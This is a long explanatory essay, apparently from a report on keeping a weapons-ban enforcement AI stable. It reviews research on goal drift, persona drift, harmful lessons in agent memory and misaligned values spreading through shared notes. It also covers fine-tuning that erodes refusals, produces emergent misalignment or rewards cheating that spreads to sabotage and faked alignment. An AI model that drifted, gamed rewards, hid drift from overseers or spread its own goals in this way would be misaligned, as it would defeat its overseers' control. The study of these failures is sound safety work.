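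The main drift score is the share of the budget an agent puts into the right stocks without pressure, minus the share it puts into them under pressure. If an agent invests 80% correctly when left alone and 60% under pressure, it scores 0.2. All four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) drifted when the prompt simply stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. A more forceful prompt, which told the agents to ignore everything except their goal, removed nearly all of this drift.

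In a harder version, agents had instructions to seek profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its original goal almost perfectly even after 64 quarters, when its context held more than 90,000 tokens. Across the models, failing to sell the stocks they had bought for profit was a bigger problem than buying more of them. At the weapons agency, this kind of drift would mean failing to order needed inspections, which supervisors would find harder to notice than a bad order.

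Most of the drift disappeared when the team replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, which suggests that the main cause was not how far back in the context the instructions were. The team then kept the phase but replaced the agents' own replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies. The team considers this only suggestive evidence that models imitate the pattern of past behaviour in their context. An agency's case files contain many such patterns. If an office has cleared two hundred shipments in a row, its model may lean towards clearing the next one simply because the others were cleared.

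Newer models do much better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran it on GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, using a forceful prompt. Over 30 quarters under pressure, none showed more than minor fluctuations. The team then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and usually made it worse. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before they answer generally recognised the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently held to the right goal. After a longer version that included a change of goals, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten quarters.

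Misunderstanding may explain some of this. GPT-5-mini often fell short when the prompt did not say that the budget included stocks it already held, and consistently succeeded when the prompt did. But a clearer prompt made little difference to most of the other models.

Another of the team's tests shows that a long history can also make an agent too stable. After each model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the experimenters rewrote the system prompt to demand low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. Similarly, if the weapons agency's member states voted to exempt defensive research, a frozen system with years of case files might keep raiding the exempted laboratories because those files record many earlier raids of the same kind.

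A short test of obedience would not identify the models that are vulnerable to drift. In a short test where the system prompt and a user's message set opposite goals, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model outside the GPT-5 family, yet it drifted easily in the long runs. The standard Claude model usually followed the user in the short test but was more resistant to drift than Qwen.

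The newest models in these experiments date from late 2025, so the systems of late 2026 may well be more robust. The experiments also tested only goals set by a prompt, whereas an agency would also train its AI to support the ban. That training might help the agency or work against it. Arike and colleagues found that the most effective messages appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, which are values that developers train into models, so some of what they measured as drift may have been trained values overriding the prompt.

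### Does drift keep growing?

If drift simply accumulated, an institution with a frozen model would fail sooner or later. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that it levelled off in both artificial and realistic conversations, and that reminding the model of its goal lowered the level. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that 80% of the existing drift carries over from one turn to the next and that each turn adds 0.05. Drift then approaches

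$$\frac{0.05}{1-0.8} = 0.25$$

and stays there. If a reminder halves what each turn adds, the limit falls to 0.125. But if all of the drift carried over, there would be no limit. Permanent notes could have that effect, because a note written in one session is still there in the next.

Estimates of how soon drift appears vary widely. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reports that simulations suggest significant divergence after about 1,000 interactions, and advises treating this as an order-of-magnitude estimate. It credits the simulations to *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026), but that paper proposes a conceptual framework and leaves its predictions about drift for others to test, so the basis of the figure is unclear. A different simulation, in *Agent Drift* (2026), produced detectable drift after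 a median of 73 interactions, and the decline sped up over time. Neither figure comes from measuring real agents, so neither is a sound basis for scheduling an agency's checks.

### Drift away from the assistant character

A model trained on huge amounts of text can imitate many kinds of people. Developers then train it further to play one character, a helpful and harmless assistant. If the agency relied on this character to uphold the ban, it would want to know how reliably the model stays in character.

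Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play up to 275 roles, such as a consultant or a ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it processes text. They averaged these activations across the roles and subtracted that average from the model's average activations when it behaved normally. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activations, which they call the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its usual character.

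The team then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with programming or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. In a separate test, the further a model's first reply was from the assistant character, the more likely the model was to comply with a harmful request in the next turn. The correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52).

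This drift seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on accumulated history. That message's content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's resulting position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. A model that has drifted in a conversation about its own nature may therefore return to its usual character when someone gives it a shipping record.

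An institution can also limit this drift without changing any weights. The team's method, activation capping, adjusts the activations $h$ at several layers while the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the model's position along it, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If $\tau$ is 5, the formula moves a model at 3 up to 5 and leaves a model at 7 where it is. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that exploit role-playing, without lowering scores on tests of ability.

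*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier example of this kind of drift, a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. But Lu and colleagues' three models are much smaller than the leading ones, and most of an enforcement agency's work resembles the programming and writing conversations. The agency has more to fear from what its systems carry over between sessions.

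### What permanent memory does to conduct

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues tested a programming agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a set of ordinary software repair problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. Its weights never changed. Before this practice, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code and produced harmful code for 0.6%. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% and produced harmful code for 20.6%.

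The team also wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory suggested a harmful shortcut. In one, a medical agent had earned good ratings by reassuring people, and then a user reported a gunshot wound. Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Across seven leading models of 2025, agents took the harmful shortcut in about 72% of cases on average. GPT-5 did best but still failed often. Without the memories, no model failed any case. The team designed the memories to encourage the shortcut, so the rates in ordinary use would presumably be lower.

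The damage can come suddenly. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B behaved safely until round 60, then began granting refunds it should have refused. At some point in the previous ten rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. If an agency audited its systems once a year, one such episode a week after a clean audit could change how they behave until the next one.

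Telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules helped only partly. The programming agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original level.

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found related effects in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. They stored personal preferences, such as impatience or a concern for costs, in agents' memory, then gave the agents tasks where those preferences did not apply. For example, an inspector's taste for cheap flights should not affect how many chemical samples the laboratory tests. In all eight models, the preferences affected the settings that agents chose when they used software tools. The rate of degraded choices was between 0.38 and 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories. The team refined its 105 scenarios to expose this weakness, so these rates too are probably higher than in normal use.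 Filtering out irrelevant memories did not fully solve the problem.

*DRIFTLENS* (2026) found that memories about a user change how models reason about questions that have no checkable answer. The shifts were medium to large, between 0.35 and 0.98 standard deviations. Enforcing a ban involves many such questions, for example whether a government's excuse is good enough. Extra training reduced the shifts but did not eliminate them.

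These experiments show that memories can change what a frozen model refuses and what it prioritizes, even when nobody is attacking it. The experiments differ too much to show whether newer models handle memory better than older ones.

### Conclusions that outlast the session

Besides memories about users and tasks, an agent could write notes about its own goals. Suppose the enforcement AI is planning an inspection and considers why surprise visits matter. It concludes that their real purpose is to maintain confidence in the treaty, and saves this as a lesson. Next month, a new session reads the lesson as established guidance. It reasons that publicising a violation would damage confidence, and saves that too. Because the notes are permanent, each session can build on the last.

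This kind of reflection may be hard to avoid, because an agent that plans well has to judge whether its intermediate goals are worth pursuing. It may also look for a simple principle behind its many rules. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this value systematisation, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of something broader. For example, an enforcement AI might decide that every rule in the treaty exists to reduce deaths in war, and then permit a banned weapon that seemed likely to shorten a war.

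Parts of this process have already happened in experiments. Agents save claims they have accepted from users and reuse them in later chats, according to *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), which tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro among others. Agents also rewrite their stated values when allowed to. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), programming agents started with different sets of values, and some could edit theirs after each round of work. When the values were fixed, agents that valued openness scored highest and agents that valued conservation scored lowest. When agents could edit their values, the openness group did worse, the conservation group did better, and the spread between the groups' average scores shrank to a third of its size with fixed values. This is consistent with the work pulling different values towards whatever suited the task,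 though similar scores do not prove that the values became similar.

Those agents were explicitly invited to revise their values, but even a subtler cue might matter. The simulation in *MicroVerse* (2026), built to measure this kind of change, shows each agent its original values next to an editable current version. *MicroVerse* acknowledges that this layout may imply that change is expected. It remains conjecture that an agent doing ordinary work would revise its basic goals without such a cue and then act on the revision for years.

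### Notes that spread

If every office reads from one shared memory, a change to one office's goals can spread to all the others. Suppose one session in 10,000 writes a note that misstates the agency's purpose. An agency that runs 1,000 sessions a day would then add one such note every ten days on average, and every office could retrieve it.

Researchers have observed two things that make this plausible. The models that took over from GPT-4o mini picked up its drift from the record of its actions, although that record was a full transcript rather than a short note. Text that defines a character has also spread between chatbots with human help. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes chatbot characters that encouraged users to share prompts for recreating those characters in other conversations.

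In *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen argues that harmful values could have an advantage in this process. An AI that wants lasting influence, unlike one that only wants to finish today's inspection, has a reason to write notes that pass its values on to later instances. The desire for influence could therefore be overrepresented in the notes even if it were rare. The argument assumes that some instance acquires that desire and that other instances adopt values they read about. Nobody has yet shown AI systems spreading a new goal through a shared memory on their own initiative.

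### The case for memory that people can read

Supporters of freezing can accept all of these results and still prefer it to updating the weights. If everything an AI has learned is in text files, its supervisors can read the files, compare them with last year's, block suspicious additions and delete what they do not want. Deleting all the files restores the tested system. An institution that updates its weights can also go back to an old snapshot, but it loses everything learned since. An institution that stores what its AI learns as text can delete the note about confidence in the treaty and keep ten years of chemistry.

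Supervisors can also limit how inaccurate an AI's notes become. Lam and colleagues describe how repeated summaries can turn "I like mild spicy food" into a note that the user loves very spicy food. They propose keeping a permanent log of the original observations, which the AI cannot alter, and regularly correcting its working notes against that log. If each rewrite adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, the total error after $T$ rewrites can reach $T\epsilon$. Correcting the notes after every $N$ rewrites keeps the error near or below $N\epsilon$, however long the system runs. Over 10,000 rewrites, a correction every 50 lowers the limit from $10{,}000\epsilon$ to about $50\epsilon$.

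This result assumes that each correction leaves only a small error, and it applies only to notes that misreport what happened. The customer-service agent in Shao and colleagues' simulation did get a high rating for a bad refund, so its memory would have matched the log. It drew the wrong conclusion from an accurate record. An additional check could reject notes that contradict a protected statement of the agency's purpose. But Lam and colleagues warn that a strict filter will also reject legitimate changes, and they consider distinguishing drift from a proper update an unsolved problem.

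Correcting a note may not remove its influence. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reports that an outdated memory can still affect an agent's answer even when the agent recognises the newer one. Supervisors would do better to delete the old note and any later notes that rely on it. To check whether they had deleted enough, they could adapt an experiment from *Layered Mutability* (2026). The experiment restores an agent's original self-description, keeps the memories it gathered under an altered one, and compares its behaviour with that of an agent that never changed.

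The amount of text is also a problem, mainly because of how notes combine. If 1,000 sessions a day each leave a 1,000-token note, the agency gains about 750,000 words a day. Seven full-time staff could read that, since it would take 50 hours at 250 words a minute. But after ten years there would be 3.65 million notes and more than six trillion pairs, and nobody could test how the model behaves with each pair in its context. Reading notes one at a time might not be enough. A supervisor looking for dangerous material could easily have approved the programming agent's advice on fixing software, which nearly halved the agent's refusals.

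The agency could have another AI check the notes. If the checker has no memory of its own, it cannot drift in the same way, but it may not see why a note matters if that depends on years of earlier cases. If it reads the same memory as the systems it checks, the same notes may mislead it too.

Deleting notes also doesn't undo what the system has already done. If the enforcement AI spent a year approving shipments it should have stopped, its supervisors can restore its memory in an afternoon, but the recipients will still have the chemicals.

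The argument for freezing is much weaker when the memory is not text. A system could store its experience as lists of numbers that only the model can use, or as reasoning that its developer keeps hidden. Supervisors could still erase such a memory completely, but they could not read it, filter it by meaning or pick out the one harmful lesson. They would be in much the same position as if the system had updated its weights. An agency could be strongly tempted to allow such memory, since GPT-6 Astra did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when the harness preserved its hidden reasoning. But an agency that freezes its weights so that supervisors can see and undo what its AI learns would have to give up such gains.

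## What happens to an AI's values when its weights are updated?

Notes have limits, so an agency meant to last for centuries may eventually decide to change its model's weights. A new branch of chemistry might be too difficult for the model to learn from documents, or the archive might have grown too large to search well. The agency would then train the model on, say, ten years of case files, hoping to update its knowledge without changing its goals.

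### Why learning one thing can change another

Because a model's knowledge, skills and values share the same weights, an update meant for one can disturb the others. Training adjusts whichever weights would improve the model's answers to the current examples, even if those weights also affect other behavior.

Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights and $L$ for the loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on the training examples. The gradient $\nabla L$ is a list with one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

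$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla L,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Now let $V$ be some measure of the model's values, such as a score for how firmly it insists on surprise inspections. For a small step, the change in $V$ is roughly its own gradient multiplied by the change in the weights:

$$V(\theta') - V(\theta) \approx \nabla V \cdot (\theta' - \theta) = -\eta\, \nabla V \cdot \nabla L.$$

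The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. To this approximation, $V$ stays the same only if the dot product is zero, which for non-zero gradients means they are at right angles.

If a model has two weights, with $\nabla L = (3, 1)$, $\nabla V = (1, 0)$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the step changes the weights by $(-0.3, -0.1)$. The loss falls by about $0.1 \times (3^2 + 1^2) = 1$, as the agency wanted. The step also changes $V$ by $-0.1 \times (1 \times 3 + 0 \times 1) = -0.3$, although nobody intended this. With $\nabla V = (-1, 0)$, the same step would have raised $V$ by 0.3, and with $\nabla V = (1, -3)$, it would have left $V$ unchanged.

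Real training takes many steps, and the total change in $V$ depends heavily on whether their side effects point the same way. If each of 1,000 steps lowers $V$ by 0.0003, the total drop is again 0.3. If each step instead raises or lowers $V$ by that amount at random, most of the changes cancel and the total change is typically about 0.01.

Two random directions in a network with a billion weights are nearly at right angles. Their cosine is typically about 0.00003, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Gradients from real text are not random, and they can have much larger cosines. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the first training step on various texts in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with the direction that makes harmful answers to unrelated questions more likely. The cosine was 0.019 for computer code with security flaws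 and 0.023 for harmless chat, versus 0.0000029 for a random direction.

Training on harmless chat pushed the model towards harmful answers at least as strongly as training on flawed code did, so the cosine is a poor guide to how dangerous training data is. Nadaf does not know what this shared push consists of. The measurement covers only one model, but it suggests that an institution cannot rely on a cosine of zero as a sign that training data is safe.

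The formula applies to any side effect, whatever its cause. Suppose the retrained enforcement AI starts clearing shipments that it used to stop. It may have forgotten part of its earlier training or picked up the character of a careless official from a few bad files. It may be inventing facts about the companies involved, or the training may have rewarded it for clearing shipments. These problems need different remedies, though people tend to call them all drift.

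### Forgetting earlier training

The best-known early evidence is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo and then gave them 330 harmful requests. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with almost any harmful instruction. Ten examples with no openly harmful content that taught the model to put obedience first had a similar effect. Fine-tuning on standard datasets of helpful answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly, also weakened the models' refusals, though less. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might have forgotten some of their safety training, or that training them to be helpful worked against refusing.

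Those models are long obsolete, but newer ones show the same effect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two newer models on correct answers to 6,000 medical questions. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests then fell by 19 percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B's fell by 31 points when it answered without reasoning first and by 9 points when it reasoned first, though the 9-point drop could be noise. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and used only 35 harmful requests, so the figures are rough.

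The same training did not make either model detectably more self-interested. Kaplan asked each model 180 questions about whether it would take opportunities to gain more resources or access than its task needed. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the right answer 95.6% of the time before the training and 96.6% after. An update can therefore weaken one disposition without detectably changing another. An agency that tested only for self-interest would have missed the drop in refusals.

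Refusals may be fragile because the training that produces them is shallow. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites later work by Qi and others that found safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, where further training can easily undo it. It also cites an experiment with two rounds of training, one for safety and one for a task. Safety suffered more when the task came second, as one would expect if new training tends to overwrite what a model learned earlier.

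How much a model forgets depends on how much the update changes it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and training strengthens the successful ones. Both methods could teach the new task, but the models lost much more of their earlier ability with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning, where they lost almost none.

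They traced the difference to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the updated model's probabilities $Q$ are from the original model's probabilities $P$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_z P(z) \log \frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}.$$

Suppose a model orders a seizure in 80% of a certain kind of case and an inspection in the other 20%. If an update lowers the share of seizures to 60%, the divergence between the old and new models is about 0.09, and if it lowers the share to 20%, the divergence is about 0.83. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the divergence on the new task predicted how much the model forgot on other tasks. It accounted for 96% of the variation in a small test network and 71% in language models. Reinforcement learning keeps a model close to the original because it can only strengthen answers that the model already gives.

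The training algorithm may matter less than this distance. In the small network, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the team trained on the correct example answers closest to the original model's own probabilities. These experiments measured abilities, however, and a model could in principle keep its abilities while its values change.

### A broad change of character from narrow data

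Forgetting cannot explain every change. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, first released in February 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also told users that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and suggested hiring a hitman to deal with a husband. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, it gave such answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The team calls this emergent misalignment.

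The control experiments suggest that this effect depends on the intention the examples imply. Training on secure code did not produce it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. The team also compared its model with others that it had trained to comply with harmful requests. Those models complied but did not turn generally malicious, while the insecure-code model usually kept refusing openly harmful requests. A weapons agency that checked an updated model only by asking it for nerve-agent recipes could therefore approve a model whose character had changed.

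Training on data about many different subjects can make a model misaligned. Bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports did so, as did number sequences, full of numbers such as 666, that another model had produced under an instruction to be evil. Models without any safety training can also become misaligned in this way, so the loss of that training doesn't fully explain the effect.

Researchers disagree about why such narrow data have such broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) sorts the explanations into three groups. Fine-tuning may strengthen a malicious character that the model had already learned to imitate, the model may infer something from the intention or context behind the data, or the cause may lie in the training process itself. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* supports the third explanation. Models can learn to give bad advice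 on one subject alone, but being bad in general is a more stable and efficient solution for training to find. Experts in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict that narrow data would have such broad effects.

There is good evidence that characters a model has already learned contribute to misalignment after harmful fine-tuning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that, in four models, this fine-tuning strengthened internal features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Directly strengthening individual features made models without the harmful fine-tuning give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and weakening them in misaligned models almost restored normal behavior.

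Nadaf found the activation patterns in the original Qwen model that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one saying the same words. When Nadaf removed these patterns from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random patterns changed nothing. But without the speaker patterns, the model also failed to learn the narrow task, so removing them may have blocked more than the change of character. Removing the same patterns from the gradient had no effect (26.6% against 26.7%). The formula for a single small step still holds, but this result suggests that researchers can find a malicious character in a model's activations without learning which weight changes will bring it out.

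The weapons agency's files would contain plenty of misconduct, including forged papers and inspectors who took bribes. An update that trains the model to write reports like the corrupt inspectors' might teach it to behave as they did. The danger should be much smaller if the model is trained to write the analysis that exposed them, judging by the control experiment with code for teaching.

Harmful material may also do less damage in the context than in the weights. Kaplan gave the unmodified Qwen model 100 earlier exchanges in which it appeared to have given harmful medical advice. Its answers about self-interest differed by less than one percentage point from its answers after 100 correct exchanges, though it often ran out of room to reason and left 55 of 790 questions unanswered. Fine-tuning on 6,000 harmful answers lowered its score by about 12 points, but the comparison is unequal because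 fine-tuning used far more examples. Context can also do serious damage, as it did when the programming agent's own notes reduced its refusals by nearly half.

### Side effects of new facts

Suppose the agency trains its model on the names and owners of 5,000 new trading companies. These facts don't concern values, but training on them can still do harm. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a set of biographies to control which facts were new to a model. Training on new facts made models hallucinate (state falsehoods as facts), and the errors spread to other tasks, including questions about facts the models had already learned.

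The overall proportion of new material mattered less than whether one type of knowledge was entirely unfamiliar. When it was, models paid less attention to the key names in a question and relied too much on the surrounding words, and they did the same on similarly worded questions. An update that contains only new companies could therefore cause the enforcement AI to misremember who owns old ones. Adding a small amount of familiar material late in training substantially reduced the problem.

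From the outside, this could look like a change of values. If the updated model clears a suspicious shipment, it may have stopped caring about the ban, or it may wrongly remember that the buyer is a hospital. The agency could put the correct facts into the model's context and ask again. If the model then orders a seizure, the problem is probably its memory.

### Training by example and training by reward

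Most of these experiments measure one or two kinds of behavior. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, July 2026) covers 15, including truthfulness, refusal, flattery of users, power-seeking and willingness to accept correction or shutdown. The team trained four models, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, on mathematics and on programming, neither of which is obviously related to values.

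One method was supervised fine-tuning, and another was reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in which software tests whether the model's answer is right. Fifteen measures on four models gave 60 results, each averaged over the two tasks. Supervised fine-tuning moved these results by an average of 4.96 percentage points, and reinforcement learning moved them by 1.53. With a margin of five points, supervised fine-tuning clearly shifted 18 results and left 32 equivalent to the original, while reinforcement learning clearly shifted 3 and left 47 equivalent. For each method, the other 10 results were unclear.

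After supervised fine-tuning, conduct improved in 28 cases, got worse in 30 and did not change in two. Training on mathematics evidently does not push models towards bad values in general. But the largest change was a 26-point deterioration, and the biggest effects were in the areas an agency would care about most, which were safety and the group of measures that includes power-seeking and accepting shutdown.

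The third method was supervised fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{examples}} + \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{updated} \,\|\, \text{original}).$$

A larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to its starting point. The team tried several values on two of the models and took 112 more detailed measurements.

| Strength of the penalty, $\beta$ | Average change (percentage points) | Measurements clearly shifted, out of 112 |
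|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 |

Even the strongest penalty left more drift than reinforcement learning did. The penalty undid improvements as well as damage, because it measures only distance from the original model. Losing those improvements may be acceptable to an institution that wants to stay as it was.

Stopping training early would not have prevented the drift, since much of it had appeared by the time the models had learned their task. Some measures, such as flattery, got worse and then partly recovered, while the models' internal activations kept moving away from where they had started. An updated model that returns to its old score on a test may therefore still have changed internally.

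### The stage at which a model acquires its values

Developers usually train a model in stages. The model first learns to predict text, then goes through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and then preference training, in which it learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. If one stage mostly determines a model's values, an institution should be most careful with updates that resemble that stage.

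In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through these stages. At intervals they asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested subjects, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed. Most of the change came early in supervised fine-tuning. When a Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca instead, the probability of a neutral answer hardly changed, and the probability of a supportive one rose by 0.15.

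In WildChat, 72% of the answers about immigration were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Models trained on each dataset learned its stance, although nobody built either one to teach a view on immigration. If the agency's old case files usually give governments the benefit of the doubt, a model that learns chemistry from them may learn to do the same.

Preference training on two standard datasets changed stances much less. The team calls the change "minimal", which seems to understate it, since one algorithm raised support on climate change by 0.27. They attribute the small effects to the data, in which the better and worse answers differ mainly in style. When the researchers wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides, one common algorithm raised support for immigration by 0.53, while another, which penalises distance from the earlier model, barely moved it. A model's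 political stances are also only part of its values, and are weak evidence of whether it would pursue a ban under pressure.

Google DeepMind found something similar in much larger models. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, it reports that versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash trained only with text prediction and supervised fine-tuning scored much like the finished products on safety tests. The team does not claim that this holds for other model families, and Olmo 3, an open model, is a partial exception. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found that its safety-related values rose during supervised fine-tuning and then fell during preference training. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* also reports large changes in Olmo at both stages, and the smallest changes during reinforcement learning.

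So preference training can change values considerably, but reinforcement learning has changed them least in each of these comparisons. Sun and colleagues also predicted much of the change in Olmo's values from the preference data alone, before any training (a rank correlation of 0.74). An agency could use such a forecast to reject a dangerous dataset. Removing bad examples is less promising, since Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that such filtering often works surprisingly poorly.

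### Rewards met on the job

In the July 2026 comparison, reinforcement learning rewarded mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. This may make it look like the safe choice, but a weapons agency's rewards would seldom be so reliable. A lawyer whose firm pays for billable hours may gradually become less honest about how long the work took, and a salesperson may become better at manipulating customers. Both changes come from learning what the job rewards, not from forgetting or a side effect.

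Before a model goes into use, its developer chooses the training tasks and can remove those that reward bad conduct, but a model that keeps learning at work learns from whatever work arrives. For instance, if the agency scored its enforcement AI by how many cases it closed without a formal dispute, training would favour giving governments advance notice of inspections. Each update would work as intended and improve the score. The dot product $\nabla V \cdot \nabla L$ would stay positive from one step to the next, so the decreases in $V$ would add up instead of cancelling. Restoring an old snapshot would help only until training on the same score produced the same change again.

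The damage may also spread beyond the conduct that earned the reward. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which a model learned to cheat on realistic coding tasks during reinforcement learning. It then misbehaved on six other tests, including ones for sabotage and for pretending to share its trainers' aims. After further safety training in a chat format, the model looked well behaved in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. An agency that noticed the problem in its enforcement AI and retrained it with a few thousand polite conversations could easily think the problem was solved.

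The billable-hours comparison is still an analogy. The coding experiment shows that a bad reward can change a model's wider conduct, but not how quickly ordinary office work would change it or whether the change would level off. The customer-service agent that began granting improper refunds after one high rating learned to do so from its written memory, where the lesson is easier to find than it would be in the weights.

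### Do deliberate experiments exaggerate drift?

Every training answer in the insecure-code experiment was bad. Betley and colleagues cite a later study in which broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure. In that study, a little further training on harmless examples notably reduced the misalignment. This looks reassuring, since an agency's files would presumably be mostly sound.

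Kaplan's results make it less so. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on sets of 6,000 medical answers containing different shares of subtly harmful advice, then tested its self-interest with reasoning on and off. The figures are changes in the percentage of good answers, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice.

| Share of harmful answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
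| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model seems unaffected until about nine-tenths of the training data are harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights show drift that grows steadily as the harmful share rises. When 75% of the data were harmful, as few as 256 tokens of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the drift. Kaplan found little sign of deliberate deception, since the reasoning usually showed no more drift than the answers. But an agency that tested its model with reasoning on and then shortened the reasoning to save money could expose the drift without changing the weights.

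Mixing in good data can hide a problem in other ways too. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which diluting the bad data, or training on harmless data afterwards, removed the signs of misalignment from general tests. The models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original bad examples. An enforcement AI might therefore pass every standard test and misbehave only on the kind of shipment the corrupt files covered.

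The source of the text also matters. Vetter and colleagues found that training on harmful documents written by humans did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a model generated from the same content did. Most experiments use generated data, so the danger may be lower than in those experiments for an organisation that learns from human records. But in an AI institution, AI systems write most of the records. Unless the agency keeps human reports separate, its training data will increasingly resemble the riskier, model-generated kind.

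Narrow training may also be unrepresentative. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) report in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that it leaves strong biases in a model's activations, which simple tools can detect. An update on ten years of varied casework might leave a weaker mark. But variety doesn't guarantee safety. When Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects, the model became more misaligned than the subjects' separate effects could explain.

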